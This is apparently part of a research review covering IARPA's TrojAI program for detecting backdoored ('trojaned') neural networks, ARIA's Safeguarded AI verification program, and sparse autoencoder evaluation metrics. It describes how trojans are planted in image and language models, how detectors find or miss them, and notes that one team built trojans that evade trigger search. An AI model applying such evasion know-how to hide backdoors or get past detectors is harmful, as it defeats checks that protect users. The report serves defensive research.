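Both detectors rank the models in the same order. Three trojaned and three clean models make nine pairs, and only Trojaned 3 and Clean 1 are in the wrong order, so both detectors have a ROC-AUC of 8/9. But for the two models B gets wrong, it gives the wrong answer a probability close to 1, so its cross-entropy is worse than the 0.69 a detector would get by always outputting 0.5. B is badly calibrated, meaning its probabilities do not match how often it is right.

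TrojAI began with cross-entropy as its main measure, and the teams put a lot of work into adjusting their probabilities. In a malware round that opened in December 2022, one team limited its detector to two answers and got the round's lowest cross-entropy, 0.147, with a ROC-AUC of 0.958. The team later submitted a detector without this restriction. It separated trojaned from clean models better, with a ROC-AUC of 0.992, but scored worse on the program's main measure, with a cross-entropy of 0.244.

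The program then made ROC-AUC its primary measure and continued to report cross-entropy. ROC-AUC shows whether a detector can tell trojaned models from clean ones, while cross-entropy also reflects how well calibrated its probabilities are. An engineer with a single suspicious model needs a calibrated probability because there are no other models to rank it against.

### Reading the weights and searching for the trigger

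The teams settled on two main methods. One, weight analysis, looks for statistical traces of a trojan in the model's weights, without running the model. For each layer, the software calculates summary figures such as the largest weight, the average and the spread. It does this for many models known to be clean or trojaned, then trains an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier can then check a new model very quickly.

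ICSI's version had a ROC-AUC of 0.99 on two malware rounds and one round of game-playing agents, but 0.75 on object detectors and 0.72 on a third malware round. The method tends to work less well on larger models, because a large network has many weights that its main task barely needs, and a trojan can be spread thinly across them. It also needs example models, which are expensive to make for language models.

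How well weight analysis works also depends on how the developer made the model. If many models start from the same published network, the software can subtract the original weights and examine what changed. If each model starts from random weights, there is no original to subtract, and the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. One team sorted the weights by size before comparing them to deal with this. Sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on small digit-recognising networks from another competition, but lowered it from 1.0 to 0.80 on one group of TrojAI's image classifiers, which started from a published network.

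Trigger inversion runs the model and searches for an input that sets off the trojan. With an image classifier, the software adds a patch to some clean pictures, calculates how each pixel of the patch should change to push the model towards a chosen wrong label, and changes the patch accordingly. It repeats this many times for each label. A large enough patch can fool most models, but a small patch that makes the model label almost any picture "speed limit sign" suggests that someone trained the model to respond to it.

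This is slow, because the software has to consider many labels, positions and shapes. In one object-detection round the teams had ten minutes per model, but existing scanners needed 50 hours on average. A group at Purdue University, working with Peraton, cut this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising candidates early. Text is harder to search because software can't change a word slightly, so the Purdue group had the software search weighted blends of words and gradually narrowed each blend to a single word.

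Someone searching a chatbot for a trojan knows neither the trigger nor what the trojan makes the model write. The Purdue group's software looks for the response. It tries each word in the vocabulary as the start of a sentence and checks whether the model continues with the same words, and with unusual confidence, whatever the prompt. The table gives the best trigger inversion score that Reese and colleagues report for each of five rounds.

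| Round | Training models | Hidden test models | Best ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Sentiment classifiers, March 2021 | 1,656 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 121 | 185 | 0.93 |
| Network-traffic classifiers, February 2024 | 48 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 12 | 1.00 |

Trigger inversion was arguably the program's most successful method. It is also closer to interpretability than weight analysis, which produces only a probability, because anyone can check a recovered trigger by adding it to new inputs and watching what the model does. But it assumes a small, consistent trigger or a fixed response, so the search may have no definite target if a trojan depends on, for example, the subject of a conversation. One of the program's teams also devised trojans that evaded this kind of search.

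### Scores on unfamiliar models

In the April 2024 round, four teams' detectors had a perfect ROC-AUC. A model qualified for that round only if every trojan in it worked at least 95 per cent of the time. The evaluators later ran the four detectors on 12 rejected models whose trojans all worked less often. The scores varied widely, and the worst fell to about chance.

A less reliable trojan is still dangerous if an attacker can try the trigger many times, or if many people use the model. It is probably harder to detect because a search for unusually confident responses has a weaker signal to find. The evidence is thin, however, because both sets had only 12 models. With so few, a good but imperfect detector could easily get a perfect score by luck, and a few unlucky errors could ruin its score.

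Detector performance fell much less in the same experiment on an earlier round. In August 2023 the teams had tested detectors on 240 question-answering models. The evaluators replaced the trojaned models with rejected ones whose trojans were much weaker, then reran every submission. The median fall in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. Detectors that do well on reliable trojans therefore do not always fail on unreliable ones. The difference between the rounds might be due to the type of model, the teams' methods or the small number of language models, but the experiments cannot separate these explanations.

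The evaluators also tested detectors from each of three image-classifier rounds, held in August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021, on models from the other two. The task was the same in each round, but the mix of models and triggers changed. Arm's team, working with the University of California San Diego, did well on the December models and poorly on those from the other two rounds. SRI's February detector did well only on the February models. The Purdue group's detectors carried over better with each round, and some of its February entries also did well on the August models.

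This is overfitting, in which a method learns the peculiarities of the examples used to develop it instead of the general pattern. The hidden test set exposed one form of it almost immediately, in the February round. Three of the Purdue group's early submissions were very accurate on the public training models but poor on the hidden ones. The group's next submission was less accurate on the training models but more accurate on the hidden ones. Without the hidden models, the group would have had good reason to keep an earlier, worse detector.

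Detectors did not score noticeably better on the test set than on the holdout set, so the teams do not seem to have exploited their repeated submissions. But the testers had made the test and holdout models in the same way as the training models. A detector tuned to the way they made that round's models would do well on all three sets, and its leaderboard scores would not reveal the overfitting. The evaluators found it only by running detectors on models from outside the round.

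To find out which differences mattered, researchers fitted a decision tree that used each model's training settings to predict how accurately a detector would judge it. Many detectors coped well with changes in the model's architecture or training data, but were extremely sensitive to other factors, including the number of passes through the training data, the size of each adjustment to the weights, the model's accuracy and the characteristics of the trigger. This is a problem for a buyer, who may not know any of these settings, while an attacker can choose them.

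Some methods did carry over. SRI built a detector for game-playing agents that measured how strongly each part of the scene influenced the agent's choices. Lava deterred agents without a trojan but often did not deter trojaned ones. The detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.99 on one game and, without any adjustment, 0.98 on a version with randomised layouts. The Purdue group's language-model detector also got a perfect score on its first attempt at a revised version of the round. In both cases the new models closely resembled the old ones. Every team had to do a lot of extra work to move to a different kind of model, such as from images to text.

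### Clean models that look trojaned

The detectors also raised false alarms, often about the same models. In nine of the first twelve rounds, between 4 and 14 per cent of the clean models were wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams' best detectors.

One explanation is that a model can acquire something like a trojan by accident. If nearly every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, the model may learn to associate grass with cows, and anyone who discovers this can exploit it. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural" trojans. To look for them, the evaluators designed small patches to make each traffic-sign classifier from a 2022 round misclassify signs. In the trojaned models, some patches turned out to be copies of the planted trigger. After the evaluators excluded these, the remaining patches worked about as well on clean models as on trojaned ones.

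A detector that finds such a patch in a clean model has found a real flaw, but TrojAI counted it as a mistake because the answer key recorded whether somebody had tampered with the model. Tampering matters to an intelligence agency because it can reveal an enemy, but an engineer about to put the classifier in a car cares more about whether a sticker can make it misread a stop sign than about how the flaw got there. It is uncertain how many of the false alarms had this cause, because the evaluators did not confirm that the commonly misjudged models contained natural trojans.

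The Purdue group found a way to distinguish natural triggers from planted ones. Suppose a patch turns "dog" into "cat". The group's software identifies the features inside the network that normally distinguish cats from dogs, and compares them with the features that the patch activates. If they largely match, the trigger is probably natural, because the patch is exploiting features the network already uses to tell the two animals apart. Otherwise, somebody may have planted it. Adding this check made several detectors more accurate, which is one of the program's clearest examples of an internal explanation being useful in practice.

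### Looking for the trojan inside the model

Late in the program, evaluators at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute tested two interpretability tools on trojaned models. The evaluators knew what trojan each model contained, so they could tell whether the tools had found it.

The first experiment used linear probes on 40 language models. For each trojan, the evaluators averaged the activations for texts in which it fired and for texts in which it did not, and used the difference as the probe. Such a probe might detect only the last word of the trigger, so in one version of the test they added that word to the clean texts. At the model's input, the probe then did no better than guessing. A few layers later, it could detect when the trojan was about to fire, and for most trojans its accuracy levelled off after about the fourth layer.

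When the evaluators used the best layer for each trojan, the average ROC-AUC was 0.935 and the median was 0.993. These figures are slightly inflated because the evaluators picked the best layer using the same texts that they scored. The average was 0.998 for models that had learned to give the hidden response immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 for those that had learned to give it at any later point. Although the trojans differed only in this detail of their training, a milestone of 0.95 would have been trivial for the first group and out of reach for most of the second.

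The probes also address a different problem from the one TrojAI was set up to solve. The evaluators needed the trigger to train a probe. An engineer who already knows the trigger can use a probe to watch for it, but one who only suspects that a downloaded model contains a trojan has nothing to train the probe on.

Sparse autoencoders might help here, since they extract features without anyone specifying what to look for. The evaluators trained them on every layer of two question-answering models, one clean and one with a trojan triggered by the word "playfully". Many of the features had a readable theme, such as quantities or music. If a feature represented the trojan, adding "playfully" to a text should have changed the set of active features more in the trojaned model than in the clean one. As a control, the evaluators repeated the comparison with "talkative", which triggered nothing.

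In several layers, the active features changed more in the trojaned model, but this also happened in comparisons of only harmless texts, so the evaluators could not conclude that any feature represented the trojan. The test used a single pair of models, which makes it weak evidence against sparse autoencoders in general. It still illustrates why having readable features is a poor measure of success, because these autoencoders had plenty of them and did not isolate the one behaviour the evaluators knew was there.

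A third experiment tested whether people could recognise a recovered trigger. Trigger inversion tends to produce smudged, abstract patches, so the institute's researchers used an image generator to turn them into clearer pictures. Their entry came second in a 2024 competition, in which 100 people saw the pictures and chose what each trigger was from eight options. They were right 92 per cent of the time for a clownfish and 85 per cent for a fork, but only 3 per cent for an apple. For the four trojans triggered by a texture or style, such as wood grain, they averaged 12.5 per cent, the same as guessing.

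### Did TrojAI meet its objectives?

Reese and colleagues conclude that the program was "successful in achieving its core objectives". In their summary, they also call large language models an "unsolved security challenge" and describe traditional detection methods as obsolete for them. Both statements can be true if the objectives are those of 2019, when the typical model was an image classifier with a few million weights. For such models, the program produced detectors with a ROC-AUC above 0.9 on hidden test sets large enough to be convincing. But IARPA wanted engineers to be able to check a system before deploying it, and many of the systems they now want to deploy are language models.

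The perfect scores on language models are consistent with the pessimistic summary, because the trojans in that round were simple, each with a fixed phrase as its trigger and a fixed phrase as its response. Newer trojans can respond to an idea or to the course of a conversation, and there are far too many possible texts to search. The largest models in the program had 9 billion weights, and Reese and colleagues list models above 7 billion, reasoning models and AI agents among the areas the program did not adequately cover. It is therefore unknown how well the detectors would work on a frontier lab's models.

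TrojAI had less success removing trojans than finding them. It scored removal by "fidelity", which multiplies the proportional fall in the trojan's success rate by the share of the model's ordinary ability that survives. A perfect repair scores 1, but even a good score does not guarantee that the trojan is gone. SRI's best method scored above 0.9 on image classifiers. On language models, the best score in a snapshot of the leaderboard was 0.52, and NIST's own example code scored 0.45.

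Use outside the program is hard to judge so soon. Kristopher Reese, the program manager, told AFCEA, a US defence technology association, that he hoped the work would lead to a commercial antivirus for AI models. The program's public collection of models may stay useful longer than its detectors. Reese and his colleagues report that researchers around the world have used the models to develop new methods, though fewer outsiders took part than IARPA had hoped.

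A program could test whether its methods carry over by withholding a whole round as well as individual models. The round would contain models of a different size and a type of trojan that no team had seen, and evaluators would run every detector on it once at the end of each phase. TrojAI's evaluators could have built such a test from their rejected models, but they used those models only after the teams had built their detectors, when the results could no longer influence which methods the program backed.

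## ARIA's Safeguarded AI: a program overtaken by the technology

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million UK program to obtain mathematical guarantees about what AI systems will do. It is not an interpretability program, because an engineer could receive a proof that a neural network will keep a power grid stable without learning how the network does it. The program is relevant here because frontier models improved faster than its managers had planned for. Within about two years of publishing their plan, the managers had cancelled one of the program's three parts and redirected another.

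The program belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which follows the ARPA model. ARIA's Programme Directors usually serve three years, with a possible two-year extension, and the agency's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents the limit as a source of urgency. The first director of Safeguarded AI was David Dalrymple, a software engineer.

### A gatekeeper for AI

The original thesis, by Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, starts from the limits of testing. Suppose a company runs an AI system that balances an electricity grid through 10,000 simulated days without a blackout. It can be fairly confident that blackouts are rare on days like those, but it has learned little about kinds of day that the simulation never produced. Dalrymple wanted a proof that covers every case a mathematical model of the grid allows:

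for every plausible starting condition: probability of an unsafe outcome ≤ p

In one of his examples, the unsafe outcome is that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing, and the limit is 1 in 10,000.

Dalrymple called the process for producing such proofs a "gatekeeper". Frontier models would help experts write the mathematical model and the safety requirement, and people would review every change. Another AI would train a controller designed to be easy to verify, and a third would search for a proof that the controller met the requirement. A small, trusted program would then check the proof, and the company would deploy the controller only if the proof passed.

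Nobody has to trust the AI that finds the proof, because checking a proof can be much easier than finding one. Finding the factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but anyone can check the answer, 89 × 97, with one multiplication. The mathematical model is harder to check. If it leaves out newly installed solar panels, the proof doesn't cover what happens when they all stop generating at once.

The program had three technical areas, each aimed at a claim that sceptics made:

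- The first would build tools, including a language for models and safety requirements and software to check proofs. Sceptics said that nobody could specify safety in the real world.
- The second would adapt frontier models to do the modelling, training and proof search. Here the objection was that systems with guarantees could not compete with ordinary ones.
- The third would apply the results in areas such as power grids, clinical trials and supply chains, to answer the claim that nobody would use them.

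Dalrymple also hoped to persuade governments and companies to use frontier AI only inside such safeguards. He thought they might agree if the approach could be ready in under 15 years and deliver more than 5 per cent of the economic value of unconstrained AI. The plan therefore depended on forecasts of how fast AI would improve and how its developers would release it.

### The call that ARIA stopped

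ARIA set aside £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, for the machine-learning area and wanted a single UK non-profit to do all the work. Dalrymple had wondered in his thesis whether the area would attract strong enough people, and ARIA was already looking for possible founders for the non-profit in August 2024 (ARIA, 2024). In April 2025, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a preliminary call, offered £1 million for up to five teams to prepare full proposals.

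The main call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), opened on 25 June. Proposals had to be 30 to 50 pages long, with up to ten pages on the technical questions and up to forty on the organisation's governance, security, finances and staffing. Applicants needed conditional commitments of at least £3.6 million from other funders. Companies and universities could not host the work directly, but could set up a separate non-profit to do so. Teams without preparation money could also apply, and ARIA's *Phase 1* (2025), a notice on a jobs site, invited late entrants until 17 August.

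ARIA then stopped the call shortly before applications closed. It gave its account in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview with Dalrymple published on 28 November 2025. The stated deadline for applications was 1 October, so ARIA probably made the decision in September, unless it had extended the deadline.

Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and that measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, showed the same. He now expected that many of the abilities the new organisation was supposed to develop would arrive soon without it. He mentioned to Nora Ammann, the program's technical specialist, and to ARIA's chief technology officer that they would more likely than not select no team. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised this was possible,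 but quickly agreed, and ARIA's chief executive approved it on a call. According to ARIA, only these four people took part in the decision.

Some months after the money went to the tools, ARIA also changed the applications area, for a different reason. ARIA's program page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that the area was meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chatbot, but that progress in frontier AI had since disproved "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". ARIA cancelled the planned second phase, let the existing projects run to their scheduled end, and chose cybersecurity as the new focus.

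| Area | Plan in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A language, a platform and a proof checker | Continuing, with a wider scope and the £18 million |
| Machine learning | One organisation adapting frontier models | Cancelled |
| Applications | Two to four full teams in areas such as energy or clinical trials | Second phase cancelled; new funding for cybersecurity |

### A new director and a new thesis

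In spring 2026, after almost three years, Dalrymple became the program's technical adviser and Ammann took over as director. At ARPA-E, a change of director sometimes left teams with a manager who had little interest in their work. That was less likely here because Ammann had helped run the program since before it began.

*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's new thesis of May 2026, starts from a different problem: AI agents write software faster than people can check it. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, which would take a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. She wants AI agents to write proofs along with the code. If a firewall is supposed to block a certain kind of message, a test can try a million such messages, while a proof covers all of them. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely,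 so the program now aims to make society more resilient to AI.

The new focus on cybersecurity has a precedent in HACMS, a DARPA program whose verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. The new focus also makes ARIA's program easier to evaluate. ARIA's funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, describes eight-week work cycles and a central "red team" that will attack each verified system. If the red team gets in, the proof was wrong or rested on a false assumption. ARIA can learn this long before it could learn whether a new way of running a power grid was safe.

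### Who gained and who paid

ARIA's decision arguably shows the ARPA model working well. The agency had divided the machine-learning area into stages, so it offered only £1 million for proposals before it had to commit £18 million. A conventional funder might have made the award because the budget and timetable required it. The winning team would then have spent 2026 and 2027 adapting models that newer ones were likely to surpass.

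But ARIA could change course easily because it had no contract to break and no research staff to lay off. A manager who ends a running project has both problems. ARIA also spent the £18 million elsewhere in the program rather than saving it, so whether the public gained depends on how valuable the tools turn out to be.

The less favourable reading is that ARIA made a multi-year technical bet, found it wrong within two years, and left applicants with much of the cost. The preparation funding gives a rough idea of that cost, since £1 million divided among five teams is £200,000 each for three and a half months' work. Teams that entered without this support paid for their own preparation, and most of the work was presumably done by the time ARIA stopped the call. Teams had also asked outside funders for money and may have asked people to commit to changing jobs.

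ARIA's own account makes the timing of the cancellation hard to defend. Dalrymple cited a 12-month trend, and most of those months had passed when the main call opened in June. ARIA clearly knew about the issue by then, because the call asked applicants to predict how their results would improve over two years, "accounting for generic AI capabilities improvements". The cancellation depended on the same question, and by stopping before the deadline, ARIA gave up the chance to compare the applicants' answers with its director's view.

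ARIA might have found no suitable team even if AI had progressed more slowly. The call required a group that could do leading machine-learning research, build a secure non-profit in Britain and raise outside money, all within months. Dalrymple said he expected to select nobody because the value of the work was falling, but outsiders can't tell how much the call's demands also contributed without seeing the proposals.

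His forecast was more convincing for proof search than for controllers that are easy to verify. Companies have strong commercial reasons to make general-purpose models better at mathematics and programming, which help with proof search. They have less reason to train easily verified controllers, since most of their customers do not ask for proofs. Dalrymple said that "many" of the abilities would arrive by default, but ARIA cancelled the whole area. Part of the remaining work may survive in the tools, because Ammann's plan includes support for proofs about neural controllers.

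### What the program has produced

The tools are unfinished, so nobody can yet say whether they reduce the work of verification. The theory came first, and the theory teams were together supposed to produce a single dissertation-length definition of the languages for models, requirements and proofs. ARIA's 2025 timetable scheduled the handover of this definition to the software developers for September 2026. In August 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed 22 theory teams and marked seven of them "closed" without giving a reason. Those seven may have finished, or ARIA may have stopped them.

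Some results have appeared as papers, including one on Ammann's reading list from April 2026 by Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who both lead funded projects. It is about combining proofs that the parts of a system are stable into a proof about the whole. The start-up HASH, one of the application teams, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. This is useful preparation, but far from the 2024 goal of an AI system that has guarantees and outperforms existing operations.

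The cancellation also left the tools without their first major user and future maintainer. ARIA had offered £14.2 million for the software platform and its user interface, with a decision after 12 months on whether to continue. The machine-learning organisation was supposed to approve the initial requirements for this software in May 2026 and take over its maintenance in 2027. Ammann lists long-term maintenance among the questions she has yet to settle.

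Her new plan could be overtaken too. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* describes several companies that have recently entered the field. One of them, Harmonic, used its AI agent to fix bugs in a library for arithmetic on very large numbers and to prove that a faster version was equivalent to the original. Ammann acknowledges that the program is a set of bets "about a moving target" and plans to keep revising what counts as ambitious. The program is due to end in late 2027.

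### Planning around the frontier labs

Any three-to-five-year plan for AI research includes a guess about what frontier labs will develop anyway. Suppose a program expects to produce a capability in three years, and its manager thinks the labs would take seven, so the program would make it available four years early. If the labs take only three and a half years, the public gets it six months early, which is an eighth of the expected benefit for the same money. The program's quarterly reports would not show this shortfall, because the research team could still meet every milestone on time.

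Parts of interpretability face this risk, especially the automated explanation of model components. Researchers already use language models to describe what a feature or a pattern of activations represents, and a better general model is likely to write better descriptions. For example, a program might pay for a specialised model whose descriptions correctly predict a feature's behaviour 70 per cent of the time, when the best general model manages 50. A year later, the specialised model could reach its milestone of 80 per cent, but if a new general model scores 78, the lead has shrunk from 20 points to 2. Software agents that plan and run interpretability experiments could lose their lead in the same way, as could any method fitted closely to one generation of models.

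A manager can watch for this by measuring the program's lead over off-the-shelf tools as well as its score. ARIA's call asked for a baseline from such tools, and a program could repeat that measurement whenever a lab releases a new model. AI Forge revises its research challenges every six months, which is a related safeguard.

The opposite mistake is to rely on the labs for something they never supply. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned away from trying to explain networks completely, and Anthropic's has since made a similar change. If a public program left this goal to companies, few of them might be pursuing it. Labs also have little reason to build test models with known internal workings for outsiders to use.

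ARIA responded by funding tools that become more useful as AI improves. This makes sense for proofs, because a more capable model can write more of them and a small program can reject the invalid ones. Interpretability has no comparable program for checking explanations, so a model that writes them ten times as fast gives researchers ten times as many to test, and a more fluent model will make more plausible mistakes. Funding better ways to test explanations is therefore a safer use of public money than funding another system to write them.

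## Sparse autoencoders, 2023 to 2026: what a milestone would have rewarded

ARIA's managers had to guess what frontier labs would build without them. A manager who wanted to fund interpretability in 2023 would also have needed to decide what to measure. One method, the sparse autoencoder, had begun to look promising. Frontier labs and independent researchers did most of the work on it, and its scores on standard metrics improved within two years. Its usefulness improved much less, so a program that paid for better scores would have paid for a lot of progress that did little to make the method more useful.

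### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the superposition hypothesis is right, a single neuron often reflects several unrelated features. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate them. Its encoder takes x, the list of activations at one point in the model, and calculates h, a much longer list with one strength for each feature. Most of these strengths should be zero. Its decoder multiplies the strength of each active feature by that feature's "direction", a fixed pattern of activations, and adds up the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x.

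Training adjusts the autoencoder's own weights to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard version:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of all the feature strengths multiplied by λ, so a larger λ penalizes strength more heavily. Nobody specifies in advance which features the autoencoder should learn.

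Suppose a model has only two neurons, with activations (3, 4), and λ is 0.1. The autoencoder has three features, with directions A = (0.6, 0.8), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 1). The table compares three ways of representing the same activations.

| Active features | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B at 3, C at 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| A at 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
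| A at 4.95 | (2.97, 3.96) | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

Using B and C amounts to reading the two neurons separately. Feature A reproduces the same activations with a smaller penalty, so training favours it. If this pattern occurred whenever a text mentioned Paris, A might be a "Paris" feature.

The last row shows a side effect. The loss is lowest when A is slightly too weak, because weakening A lowers the penalty by more than the small error adds to the loss. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) introduced a design that reduces such side effects.

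The penalty can also distort what a feature means. A text about a pig should activate both "pig" and "mammal", but the penalty is higher for two active features than for one. The autoencoder can lower its loss by learning "pig" and "mammal, except pigs" instead. The reconstruction is just as accurate with fewer active features, but anyone who relies on the label "mammal" will be wrong about pigs. Karvonen and colleagues call this feature absorption. Their example is a feature for words starting with S that is active on 95 per cent of such words and inexplicably inactive on the rest.

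### The usual scores

Sparsity is the average number of features active on each token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers usually aim for 20 to 200 active features out of a set that may contain tens of thousands.

Reconstruction has a simple measure, the squared error, and a more practical one called "loss recovered". To calculate the second, researchers replace the activations inside the language model with the autoencoder's reconstruction and see how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. They compare this damage with the damage from setting the activations to zero:

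loss recovered = (error with zeros − error with reconstruction) / (error with zeros − normal error)

If the model's normal prediction error is 2.0, and it rises to 2.3 with the reconstruction and 12.0 with zeros, the score is 9.7 / 10, or 97 per cent. The score is high mainly because zeros increase the error so much. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually left a model predicting no better than one trained with less than a tenth of the computing power.

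The automated interpretability rating measures how easy the features are to describe. A language model reads the texts on which a feature is most active and writes a description. A language model then uses only that description to predict which new texts will activate the feature, and the rating is usually the share of correct predictions. Researchers still use this rating. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), for example, tests each neuron's description on 20 new texts, half of which activate the neuron, so guessing would score 0.5. Neurons averaged 0.565 in an ordinary network and 0.866 in a network designed to keep most of them inactive.

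The rating tests whether a description predicts when a feature is active in unseen text, and nobody could check tens of thousands of features by hand. But that is all it tests, and an accurate description may give no information about how the feature affects the model's answers.

A manager in 2023 would have had good reason to fund the method. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) found that the method's features had higher interpretability ratings than features from baseline methods, even when the test used randomly chosen texts.

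### Two milestones for the same program

The manager could have written either of these milestones for a two-year project:

- Reconstruction milestone: reconstruct the activations of an open language model more accurately than the 2023 design does, using the same average number of active features, at every level from 20 to 100.
- Blind-test milestone: find hidden behaviours that evaluators have planted in 40 models. Investigators with sparse autoencoders must identify at least ten more of them than equally skilled investigators who have the same access and time but only simpler tools.

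The reconstruction milestone takes far less work to check than the blind test. Karvonen and colleagues designed their whole set of tests to take one or two hours per autoencoder, and measuring reconstruction is only part of that. The blind test needs 40 specially trained models and two groups of investigators, and any mistake in matching the groups could spoil the result.

### What would have met the reconstruction milestone

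The 2024 gated design would probably have met the milestone, since Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity than the prevailing methods. Many other designs probably would have too. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs, mainly on the open model Gemma-2-2B. With fewer than 100 active features, all six newer designs reconstructed the activations better than the original one, so six separate teams could have reported success.

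Those gains did not reliably carry over to other tasks. The "Matryoshka" design, which learns broad and narrow features together, came fifth of the seven on reconstruction in this range. But with between 40 and 200 active features, it was the best on five of the study's eight measures, including how well it separated concepts. A manager who cut the teams with the weakest reconstruction might well have cut the Matryoshka team.

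A team could also have improved its scores by making its autoencoder larger. When Karvonen and colleagues increased the number of features from about 4,000 to 65,000, reconstruction and automated ratings generally improved for every design. But most designs became worse at isolating a concept in a small group of features, perhaps because a larger autoencoder splits one concept across many features.

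Some of the wider set of measures that could replace the reconstruction score are also unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the tests now in the set, which he had helped to create. Two of them, which measure what happens when researchers switch off the features linked to a concept, could give an autoencoder a lower score the longer it trained. One version of these tests gave an average score of 0.094, but scores varied so much when the test was repeated on the same autoencoder that a difference between two single scores would have to be at least 0.083 to be reliable.

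Chanin also compared four variants of the Matryoshka design, each trained three times from different random starting points. Chanin could confidently tell the variants apart on only 7 of 34 measures, and four of those seven were reconstruction measures. On several of the others, each set of starting points produced a different winner. In a program with quarterly reviews, a manager could therefore reward a team for a lucky starting point.

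### High ratings for networks that have learned nothing

Adding a minimum automated rating to the milestone would not have solved the problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion weights) and on copies with random weights, then rated 100 features from each autoencoder. This comparison is the counterpart of the randomisation test for saliency maps.

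In the largest model, the ratings for the trained and random versions overlapped. The two were easier to tell apart in smaller models, which is worrying for a program that intends to move on to larger ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model random noise in place of words, and the ratings fell to near chance.

A random network can get good ratings because language itself has structure. Even with random weights, a network may respond in a similar way each time the word "Tuesday" appears, so an autoencoder can learn a "Tuesday" feature that is easy to describe and predict. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety of tokens. Training therefore adds something for an autoencoder to find, but the average rating does not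 measure it.

Averaging causes another problem, which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2025. Suppose an autoencoder has 10,000 features, of which 9,900 each respond to one rare pair of words and have a rating of 0.95. The other 100 are active on every text, account for most of the reconstruction and are unreadable, with a rating of 0.5. The average rating is about 0.95. But if a typical text activates all 100 unreadable features and five readable ones, the average over the features a user would see is only 0.52. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting each rating by how often the feature is active.

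Researchers can check directly whether an autoencoder finds the right features only by using artificial data, where they have chosen the features themselves. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran one such test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* and found that autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of the true features. Heap and colleagues had recovered nearly all the features in a toy dataset when the autoencoder had enough features and the penalty was in the right range. Success evidently depends heavily on the data and the settings, and nobody knows which artificial dataset is more like a real language model.

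### Comparisons with simpler methods

In 2025 two groups tested whether sparse autoencoders improved probes. An ordinary linear probe uses all the activations at one point in a model, but researchers can instead train a probe on a handful of autoencoder features. If those features match meaningful concepts, the probe should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training examples.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoder probes with five standard methods, including an ordinary linear probe, on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline had appeared on a front page or a sentence was grammatical. To imitate an engineer choosing between tools, the researchers picked whichever method did best on one set of examples and scored it on another. With plenty of data, they picked the autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113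 tasks, and the average score was slightly lower than when the autoencoder was not an option. They also found no consistent advantage from autoencoder probes when data was scarce or unbalanced, when some labels were wrong, or when test examples differed from the training examples.

One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with a ROC-AUC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French. The feature was not active on the French phrase at all. Its English label was accurate, but an engineer would have been wrong to assume that it represented the idea of a living room.

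The choice of baseline made a large difference. At first, the autoencoder probes read only the last token of each text and beat the baselines on 2.2 per cent of tasks. The figure rose to 19.6 per cent when the researchers let the probes read the whole text, but the baselines were still reading only the last token. When the baselines could read the whole text too, the figure fell to 8.7 per cent. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results repeatedly disappeared when the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline.

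They also compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs produced slightly better probes, but the improvement was not statistically significant. A program could therefore have met its reconstruction milestone several times without producing noticeably better probes.

The other group, Smith and colleagues, trained probes to detect harmful requests to a chatbot. Their final test used new sources of requests and new "jailbreaks", phrases designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards. The linear probe's ROC-AUC on this test was 0.999. Probes using a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples well. Probes using about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of request but distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

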